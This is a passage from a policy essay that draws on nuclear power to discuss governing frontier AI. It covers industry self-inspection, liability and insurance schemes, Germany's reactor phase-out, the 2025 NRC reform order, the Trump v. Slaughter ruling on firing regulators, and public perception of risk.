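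Competition is a serious obstacle to AI companies inspecting one another, though perhaps not an insurmountable one. Some American electricity companies have competed since the 1990s and still share safety information through INPO. But they had been sharing it for years before they began competing, and they all sell the same product. An engineer on loan from Google to inspect OpenAI might learn how to build a better model. The oil spill commission expected similar trouble over trade secrets in the oil industry, and warned that companies would also want assurance that working together on safety would not break antitrust law. An AI body could use permanent staff for the most sensitive work and have engineers from rival companies inspect only security, monitoring and incident response. Like INPO, it could pay industry salaries, which a government regulator usually cannot.

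Secrecy would do more harm in AI than in nuclear power. INPO's grades are confidential, but the public can read the NRC's inspection reports on the same plants. There are no equivalent public reports on AI companies, so a confidential grade would leave outsiders knowing no more than before. An industry body for AI would need to publish at least its main findings.

It would also have to stay out of politics. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, and the oil spill commission said that an oil industry version must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. In 2011, oil companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute. AI companies that already spend money to influence legislation might be tempted to put their safety body inside a lobby group too.

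### Who would pay for an AI disaster?

No AI law works like the Price-Anderson Act. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. In the United States, victims would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law is stronger than it looks, because a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although few tugboats carried one. A court could similarly expect an AI company to follow a published safety standard that the rest of the industry ignored.

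Under negligence law, victims must prove what went wrong inside a company that holds most of the evidence. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes copying nuclear law more closely. Frontier developers alone would be liable for AI catastrophes, even if they had not been negligent. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for better safeguards, as nuclear insurers have.

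Reddy says several things would have to change first. Insurers of AI would lack the fairly stable designs and the record of past failures, however limited, that nuclear insurers could study. Harm from AI is also harder to trace to one company than fallout is to a reactor. Reddy suggests standard safety tests to help insurers tell careful companies from careless ones, and laws requiring courts to presume in some cases that the developer's model caused the harm. Governments would also have to cover losses as large as those from an engineered pandemic, which no group of companies could pay.

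Insurers seem reluctant to cover AI. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude it from ordinary business policies. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but only because the Price-Anderson scheme covers those accidents.

A shared charge would be harder to set up for AI because so few companies train frontier models. If five of them had to provide the same $16.3 billion as the nuclear scheme, each would owe more than $3 billion for a rival's accident. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, but it could also ruin a smaller developer that had done nothing wrong, and the largest companies might use the threat of that bill to keep newcomers out. Charging each company by revenue or computing power would be fairer. It would not help much with models that anyone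 can download, because the people who altered and misused one might have no money, and its original developer might be abroad.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has a different answer to the problem of companies that cannot pay for the worst harm they might do. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging them earlier, while they are still solvent. When an AI system causes a small harm through a failure that could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company had taken. Ordinary compensation for the Medicare breach would be small because it did little damage, but under Weil's rule a court could also consider what the same agent might have done on a more important server. To set the amount, however, the court would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and METR's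 reviewers could not get a reliable estimate even from Anthropic's own risk report.

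## What happens to safety when governments change their minds?

The Price-Anderson Act has lasted since 1957 because Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until the end of 2065. Much of nuclear safety depends on commitments of that length. The newest reactors at Vogtle took four presidencies to go from certified design to commercial service, and their first licences run for forty years. Their used fuel will be dangerous for far longer, and the federal standard for burying such fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covers a million years.

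The US government has not kept even the early part of its commitment to dispose of used nuclear fuel. In 1982 Congress passed a law requiring the government to start collecting the fuel from power stations by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain as the site to study for burying it. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress then stopped funding the project. The fuel is still at the power stations, in pools and casks meant for temporary storage, and the government has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion for breaking its contracts with them. This has not caused an accident, but the companies must guard and maintain the fuel for as long as politicians disagree about where to put it.

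### Germany's two reversals

In 2000, Germany's coalition government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the country's electricity companies to phase out nuclear power, and in 2002 it put the agreement into law. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In late 2010, a centre-right coalition under Angela Merkel kept the ban but extended the working lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by fourteen.

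German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of reactor operating lives three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The seven oldest reactors shut down, and an eighth was already out of service. At the end of June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep those eight closed and to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

The German plants were no more dangerous than they had been in the autumn. The government's reactor safety advisers reported in May 2011 that the plants had larger margins against floods and power cuts than Fukushima Daiichi, although some of the older ones had little protection against an airliner crash. Merkel told parliament that the accident had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. She also faced an election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident. Her party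 had governed the state, which had four reactors, for almost sixty years, and it lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens.

The closing dates also affected safety at the plants that were still running. German law required a full safety review of each plant every ten years, but excused any plant that would close within three years of its review's due date. The last three reactors had their reviews in 2009 and skipped the ones due in 2019. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let them run until 15 April 2023 and excused them again. The extra risk over three and a half months was probably small. But the exemption was reasonable only for plants about to close, and some politicians wanted to keep the reactors for years, which would have meant either relying on a review from 2009 or stopping to do a new one.

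### What the phase-out cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), which studied the closure of more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident. The three economists used hourly records of power station operations and a machine-learning model to predict how much each station would have produced if the closed reactors had still been running. They measured the effect of the phase-out as the difference between this prediction and each station's actual output.

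Coal-fired power stations and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The economists put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study, Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper, put it higher, at about $12 billion a year. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), quotes that version's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which accounted for over 70 per cent of the cost. This implies a value of nearly $8 million per death. The total therefore depends on uncertain estimates of how many people a given amount of soot kills and how much money a life is worth.

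The economists conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to consider the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017. At the historical rate of one very large release of radiation per 10,000 reactor-years, ten reactors would have one every thousand years on average. If each release cost as much as the Fukushima accident, about $156 billion, closing the reactors avoided about $156 million of expected damage a year. That is roughly a twentieth of the economists' lowest estimate of the phase-out's annual cost. Even if an accident near a large German city cost several times as much as Fukushima, the phase-out would still cost more than the damage it was expected to avoid.

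Defenders of the phase-out reject this kind of calculation. Some members of the ethics commission that Merkel appointed in 2011 thought the damage from a nuclear accident had no clear upper limit, so nobody could multiply it by a probability and compare the result with the harm from coal. They were right that the probability is very uncertain, but that is a weak reason to accept more coal smoke, which kills people every year and whose harm is well measured.

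The defenders also say Germany could have closed its coal plants first, and that the phase-out helped win support for wind and solar power. German coal-fired generation fell by about half between 2011 and 2023. It would probably have fallen sooner if the reactors had kept running, so the decline shows that the harm was temporary but not that it was small.

Their best reply is that 2010 was the exception. Under the 2002 law, the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway, so Merkel's second reversal mostly returned the country to a plan it had negotiated earlier. On this view, much of the harm came from the 2002 decision and less of it from the panic of 2011. That is fair as history, but it doesn't change how many people died from the smoke.

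### The order to reform the NRC

American reactors stayed open after Fukushima, but the government's view of the nuclear regulator changed. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025).

The order argues that the NRC has protected Americans from remote risks without considering the harm of having less nuclear power. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government approved between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those approved since then have entered commercial service. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which in the government's view rewards slow work. The order also says that other energy sources have risks, such as air pollution, which is the same argument Jarvis and colleagues make about Germany. It calls for American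 nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

Under the order, the NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The companies behind Vogtle waited almost four years for their licences. A cap on fees prevents the agency from charging the applicant for the extra hours if a review takes too long. The agency must also reduce the burden of its inspections, reconsider its radiation limits and cut staff, though it may add people who license new reactors. When it licenses reactors, it must weigh the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety.

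That last instruction brings back part of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. Congress had already moved in this direction in 2024, when large majorities of both parties passed a law directing the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. Trump's order goes further than the law. A regulator can work efficiently without changing its view of what is safe, but one that must weigh national security in a licensing decision may approve a reactor that it would otherwise have sent back.

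The NRC can still refuse a licence under the 18-month deadline, so in one respect the deadline is less dangerous than it looks. But an engineer who finds a problem in the seventeenth month will have to choose between refusing the whole project and accepting an incomplete answer. NRC staff faced a milder version of this choice at Davis-Besse and let the plant keep running.

The agency has carried out the order more slowly than the president wanted. It finished its first major reactor rule on 22 October 2026, 17 months after he signed the order. The rule lets companies support a licence application with results from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Before finishing the rule, the NRC had to publish a draft and consider 136 sets of comments. The final version requires applicants to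 show how their reactor, site and hazards differ from those of the test, and the NRC still makes its own safety evaluation. The much broader overhaul of licensing and oversight was only a proposal in September, as gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, and the order's deadline for finishing it was 23 November.

The law also limited what the order could do. Congress had made the committee of independent safety advisers permanent after the dispute over Fermi 1, so the president could not abolish it. He instead told the NRC to shrink it to the legal minimum. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that limits the committee's reviews to new designs and other significant safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The committee's chairman supported the change, which may free the advisers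 from routine work. But small leaks and stuck valves were familiar before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the advisers will be less likely to find a serious problem in a design that the agency considers familiar.

### Is AI's demand for electricity behind it?

The order names AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power. AI companies have asked for between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think this demand is a main reason for the changes. They argue that it has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to abandon established safety methods, and that governments use the idea of an AI race with China to justify it.

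Guerra and Khlaaf point to two other orders that Trump signed on the same day. One requires the energy department to choose federal sites for reactors that would power AI data centres, and the other refers to a global race to dominate AI. The energy department has also started a pilot programme in which companies can build and run test reactors without an NRC licence. If the NRC later reviews a commercial version, it will concentrate on what is new. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that the energy department will favour speed because it also wants AI to grow. They see another conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms building their reactors.

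The government's own orders mention AI, which is good evidence that the government cares about it. There is weaker evidence that AI is the main reason for the push to speed up the NRC. Congress was already pressing the agency to move faster in 2019 and again in 2024, and people like Jack Devanney have complained about the agency for much longer. The order also gives reasons unrelated to AI, including blackouts in Spain and Portugal. AI probably made an old campaign more urgent and gave it richer supporters.

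Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about timing is stronger. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so hardly any new ones could be ready by 2028. Looser licensing rules would therefore do little to meet AI companies' immediate needs, but the reactors licensed under them could run for sixty years or more. The plants, and any weaknesses they have, will remain even if AI needs less power than expected.

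### Who can fire a safety regulator?

Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The law lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, with immediate effect, in an email that gave no cause. His term was due to run until 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

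Trump was the first president to fire an NRC commissioner, as the Washington Examiner notes in *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Even supporters of nuclear power objected, with the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warning that arbitrary dismissals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. If each president can replace the people who grant licences, investors have less reason to believe that a licence granted under one president will be respected under the next.

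The Supreme Court has since made such dismissals much harder to challenge. Trump had also fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not protect her from dismissal. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can be responsible for its use only if he can remove the officials who exercise it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it designed dozens of agencies.

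The decision concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning covers agencies that write binding rules, decide cases and enforce the law against private parties. The NRC does all three, so the president can now almost certainly remove its commissioners without cause. Justice Sonia Sotomayor began her dissent by citing the management of nuclear energy as an example of work that Congress and presidents had agreed to keep at a distance from party politics.

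On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. It voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in her post while she contests her dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes the court's appeal to a national tradition of "central banking protected from political interference". The practical case for protecting a nuclear regulator is much the same. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors, and they can cut inspections in the same way. But the court relied on the bank's history, and nuclear regulation has no comparable history going back to the country's founding.

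The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy at independent agencies to change more from one president to the next. This could hurt people who now welcome the ruling, because a future president who opposed nuclear power could fire the NRC's commissioners and appoint new ones who approved nothing.

### Rules for AI that last one presidency

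AI may need steady policy as much as reactors do, even though AI models are short-lived. A presidential term covers many generations of models, and weights that a company publishes under a lenient government will still be available under a strict one.

Federal AI policy has changed faster than nuclear policy ever did. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. The Commerce Department drafted a regulation requiring regular reports but did not finish it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That was enough to end the reporting requirement because it had never become a regulation. The NRC, by contrast, took 17 months to turn one part of an executive order into a rule.

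In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law, so California's rules on frontier models are still in force. In early June 2026 he signed another order, which set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Companies can decline to take part, and a later president could end the reviews as easily as Trump ended the reports Biden required.

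Only Congress can make rules more durable than an executive order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its backing from both parties gives it a better chance than an executive order of surviving an election.

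But blocking state laws would remove a layer of protection. After Biden's order was revoked, states could still act, and California and New York did. Nuclear power has no such protection, because federal law leaves radiation safety to the NRC. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds but said a state could not regulate their safety. So if the NRC becomes too lenient, no state can set a stricter safety standard. Trahan's office says state attorneys general could still enforce the federal AI standards. That would help if a federal agency neglected its work, but not if the standards were too weak.

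In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)). Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, but its design is useful to study because it combines a firm rule with a weak institution. The ban would last until Congress repealed it, but the president could fire the department's secretary at any time, so a president who disliked the pause could appoint someone to write lenient rules and end it.

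Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in June 2026 for an AI agency independent of the president. The Supreme Court's decision that month makes such an agency very difficult to create if it would license models or punish companies. Congress might still be able to make a body independent if it only investigated incidents and published its findings, because the court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power. That independence would be uncertain if the body could force companies to hand over records. Congress could therefore assign investigations to a body the president could not easily silence, and licensing to an agency that answered to him.

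### What can hold a policy steady?

Fixed terms did little to protect Hanson, who had four years left in his. They still slow a president a little, because the Senate must approve each replacement. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. In a commission split three to two between the parties, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto, unless the president had left that party's seats empty.

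A president who leaves the NRC without enough members to vote also delays the reactors he wants, because they need licences. If he did the same to an AI regulator, companies would carry on training models, because training requires no licence. Paralysing an agency is much less dangerous to the public when companies need its approval before they can act, although nuclear plants that already have licences would keep running.

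Fees give a regulator some protection from budget cuts. The NRC must recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, so cutting its staff saves taxpayers very little. But Congress still decides how much the agency may spend, and the May 2025 order used the fees to hurry it. A regulator that depends on fees may also worry about losing the companies that pay them, which can lead to regulatory capture. For an AI agency, a fixed yearly charge on every large developer would be safer than hourly bills, because the agency would receive the same amount whether or not it approved a model.

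Duties written into law have a better record. They can outlast a hostile president, though they still depend on Congress for funding. The safety advisers survived the 2025 order because a law requires their work, and courts can enforce such duties. In 2013 a federal court ordered the NRC to resume its review of Yucca Mountain, which the agency had dropped although the law still required it. NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in 2015, but Congress refused to provide enough money to finish licensing.

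A treaty is harder to abandon than an ordinary promise, but few treaties penalize violations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States joined in 1999, obliges governments to keep their regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. An NRC with a duty to facilitate nuclear power fits badly with that obligation. The other members can object at their regular review meetings but can do little else.

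Investment treaties can be more forceful, though they protect companies rather than the public. Vattenfall, a Swedish electricity company, took Germany to an international tribunal for closing its reactors and demanded more than €4 billion. Meanwhile, Germany's constitutional court had upheld most of the 2011 law but ruled that companies deserved compensation for some of their losses, including money they had invested because they relied on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and Vattenfall dropped its claim. The payment did not stop Germany from closing the reactors. If AI companies had a similar right to compensation, it would be more expensive to tighten safety rules after an accident, so governments should be careful about promising them stability.

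### Should voters be able to change safety policy?

All these devices limit what the winner of an election can do. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* saw this as the main fault of independent agencies. If commissioners do not answer to the president, voters who dislike their decisions have nobody to vote out. Republicans made the same point when they welcomed the ruling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, was less comfortable with the result. He wrote that electoral accountability "is a good thing" but "cannot be the only thing". Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge cases on the assumption that presidents would not control them, which is no longer true.

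The objection is serious because stability has no value of its own. Japan's nuclear policy was very stable before 2011, and that stability helped keep Fukushima Daiichi's defences too low. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, a mechanism that stopped Germany from changing course in 2011 would have saved lives, but it would also have overruled 513 elected members of parliament. People are entitled to decide that they want no reactors, or many more of them, even if the consequences are serious.

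Through their legislature, voters can decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to build reactors at all, and still leave a regulator to judge whether a particular plant meets the standard. Under British law, ministers may give the nuclear regulator general directions, but except in matters of national security, they may not tell it how to use its regulatory powers in a particular case. An elected government could likewise set the limits for frontier AI and leave a regulator to judge whether each company's model meets them.

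After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a president from firing a regulator who reaches an unwelcome conclusion about a model. It could still require the agency to publish its technical staff's findings before any decision, as it has required of the nuclear safety advisers since 1957. A president could still get a different decision, but the public could compare it with the staff's findings. The public could not make such a comparison when Hanson was fired, because the email dismissing him gave no reason.

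## What does public opinion do to a dangerous technology?

When voters change safety policy, they act on how dangerous they believe a technology is, and their beliefs often differ from engineers' estimates. Psychologists began studying this difference in the 1970s, when opposition to nuclear power was growing and many engineers attributed the opposition to ignorance.

### How people judge a hazard

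In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of people to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, as did college students. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The risk assessors ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd.

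The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, but the other groups' rankings did not. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard on the list, even though they guessed that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. They expected about a hundred times as many deaths in a disastrous year, but that explained only part of their ratings.

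Researchers asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether the harm was delayed. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many related answers. In *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), which covers 81 hazards and 18 qualities, two factors accounted for most of the pattern. The first, dread, combined lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored near the top on both. Dread mattered more, because people wanted stricter government regulation of hazards that scored higher on it.

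The first surveys covered only about a hundred laypeople, most of them from one city, but later studies in other countries found similar factors. These factors also explain why a small accident can have large effects. A minor reactor accident may suggest that the experts do not understand reactors, so people treat it as a signal of worse to come, whereas the public learns little new about trains from a crash that kills many people. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, added that journalists, campaigners and officials can strengthen or weaken such a signal as they pass it on.

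Reacting to a signal in this way can be reasonable. Anyone who had believed the Rasmussen report's estimate, for example, had good reason to believe it less after Three Mile Island. But people also react to the word "nuclear". Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology it was.

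### Three accidents and a recovery

In a 1976 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48 per cent of respondents favoured building more nuclear plants and 31 per cent opposed it. Americans were less keen to live near a plant. The table gives Gallup's figures on attitudes to a plant in the respondent's own area. The question's wording changed between 1986 and 2001, so only large differences between the earlier and later figures mean much.

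| Year | Against a local plant | Not against, or in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 45% | 42% |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | 60% | 33% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 73% | 23% |
| 2001 | 63% | 34% |
| 2007 | 59% | 40% |
| 2026 | 53% | 45% |

The first rise in opposition to nuclear power came mostly before the Three Mile Island accident, although the table seems to show each accident causing a rise. In October 1978, five months before the accident, the pollster Harris found people opposed to a plant in their community by 56 per cent to 35. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, reports that another survey just after the accident found almost no change.

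In Harris's polls, supporters of building more plants somewhere in the country led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point after it. The lead was back to 19 points by August, disappeared around the time the president's commission published its report, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. The share of people who called reactors "not so safe" had risen by only two points. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition also varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance the wording gave. About 70 per cent would accept a pause until the safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter objected to new licences if the government required better standards.

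Public opposition to nuclear power hardened in the early 1980s, and the sociologist Eugene Rosa gave two accounts of why. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) says that people were ambivalent after Three Mile Island until Chernobyl turned a large majority against new plants. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and found that Chernobyl had little effect. The second account fits the dates better, since nearly two-thirds of Americans already opposed more nuclear power by 1984, two years before Chernobyl. If it is right, many people had stopped distinguishing nuclear power from nuclear weapons.

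The Fukushima accident barely affected American opinion. Gallup found 57 per cent in favour of nuclear power just before the accident in March 2011 and the same share a year later. Support fell to 44 per cent in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap, and reached 61 per cent in 2025, one point below its record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Japanese opinion took years to recover, and polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found no majority in favour of restarting reactors until February 2023.

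American support for nuclear power has continued to recover in 2026. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46 per cent want the country to put more emphasis on it, up from 39 per cent in 2021. Republicans and Democrats disagree less about nuclear power than about any other energy source in that survey. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 38 per cent of Democrats want the government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42 and 32 per cent in 2022. The 81 per cent support reported in ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) needs more caution, because ecoAmerica is a campaign group and its question asked about using nuclear power with wind and solar "to help provide" affordable electricity.

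Dread of nuclear power can therefore fade, at least in a country that has gone decades without a serious accident. Gallup attributes the changes in support since 2010 mostly to energy prices and inflation. A new accident could quickly reverse the trend, because 53 per cent of Americans still don't want a plant near them.

### Did the accidents stop construction?

Many people believe that nuclear accidents slowed the construction of reactors. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* cites a statistical estimate that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. According to the same article, countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build a nuclear plant after Chernobyl than before.

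Estimates like these compare the years before an accident with the years after, so they can include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. American electricity companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly after the oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Worldwide, construction starts peaked in 1976. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came too late to have caused this collapse, and by then American companies were ordering hardly any new reactors.

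Public opinion could still stop plants already under construction. Companies finished about fifty of the American reactors they were building at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but abandoned dozens of others. The accident also gave opponents a new way to block a plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require an emergency plan for the surrounding area. In 1983 the county around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in any plan. The owner finished the reactor and tested it at low power, but then agreed to hand it to the state for a dollar, and the plant never went into commercial service.

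Public opinion had the clearest effect where people could vote directly on nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all its plants by 1990. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a return to it. France, Japan and South Korea kept building reactors after Chernobyl. Opponents sometimes won without a major accident to prompt the vote. Austrians voted in November 1978, before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, never to switch on a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, by a margin of less than one percentage point.

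### What the fear cost

After Fukushima, Japan's reactors closed one by one for routine inspections and did not reopen, and by May 2012 none was running. Electricity companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead and raised their prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect on health in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019).

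Electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others because some companies had relied more on nuclear power, and the economists used this difference in their study. They first estimated how much households cut their electricity use when prices rose. Then they compared deaths at the same outdoor temperatures before and after the increases. Cold weather killed more people where electricity cost more, presumably because households heated their homes less. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities had 28 per cent of the population, so the national figure would be around 4,600 if everyone else responded the same way. The economists compared their estimate with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation.

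Their estimate leaves out summer deaths and deaths from the extra air pollution. Two other economists, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, found that official campaigns to save electricity increased deaths on very hot days. On the other hand, a weaker yen and expensive oil would have raised bills somewhat even with the reactors running.

Closing the plants for inspection made sense, because Japan had just learned that its regulator had failed to check whether they could survive a flood. The length of the closure is harder to defend. By 2024, fewer than half of the reactors that could still run had restarted. The government could also have subsidised heating for poor and elderly people, which would have saved lives whatever it decided about the reactors.

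Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang attempted a much larger calculation in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024). They compared the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl in many countries and found that it slowed mainly in democracies, where governments have to pay more attention to frightened voters. They also found signs that fossil fuel interests in the United States and Britain helped turn the fear into policy. They estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power shortened people's lives by a total of about 318 million years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

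The contrast between democracies and dictatorships is more convincing than the total of 318 million years of life lost. Nearly half of that total comes from the American figure, which assumes that nuclear power would have kept growing without Chernobyl. By 1986, however, no American company had ordered a reactor for eight years, so the accident can at most have prevented a recovery that might not have come anyway. Even so, a small fraction of the total would be a far greater loss than most estimates of the harm from Chernobyl itself. Jarvis and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Germany's decision to close its reactors.

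### The case for the public

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped invent the most common type of reactor, thought that experts could not settle such arguments alone. In 1972 he coined the word "trans-science" for questions that people ask of science but science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. He calculated that an experiment to detect the expected rise in mutations from a dose of 150 millirem, similar to a year of natural background radiation, would need eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which nobody could measure without running roughly a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

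The death toll of Chernobyl is a trans-scientific question too. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* compares estimates that range from 200 to 985,000. The lowest includes little beyond deaths that doctors could trace directly to the accident. The estimate of 4,000 covers only the most contaminated areas. The estimate of 27,000 assumes that tiny doses across the northern hemisphere each add a tiny risk of cancer. The highest counts all 125,000 deaths among clean-up workers as caused by the accident. The article argues that people who call one of these numbers "the science" are hiding a choice about what to count. That criticism is fair, but the estimates aren't equally good, since many of those 125,000 workers would have died of something else by then.

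Weinberg's argument is a good reason to let voters decide how much uncertainty they will accept, but it doesn't justify leaving the harm from coal out of the comparison with nuclear power, as some members of Germany's ethics commission did.

People also had good reasons for distrust. Most Americans in the polls after Three Mile Island thought that the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had concealed the danger, and in 1984 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests it ran before the accident. The Atomic Energy Commission had withheld its own figures for the worst accident, and TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Rosa blames the public's unease partly on the industry's assurances that its plants were safe, its electricity cheap and its waste no great problem. Someone who can't check a risk estimate can still consider its author's record of honesty, and many nuclear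 organisations had a poor one.

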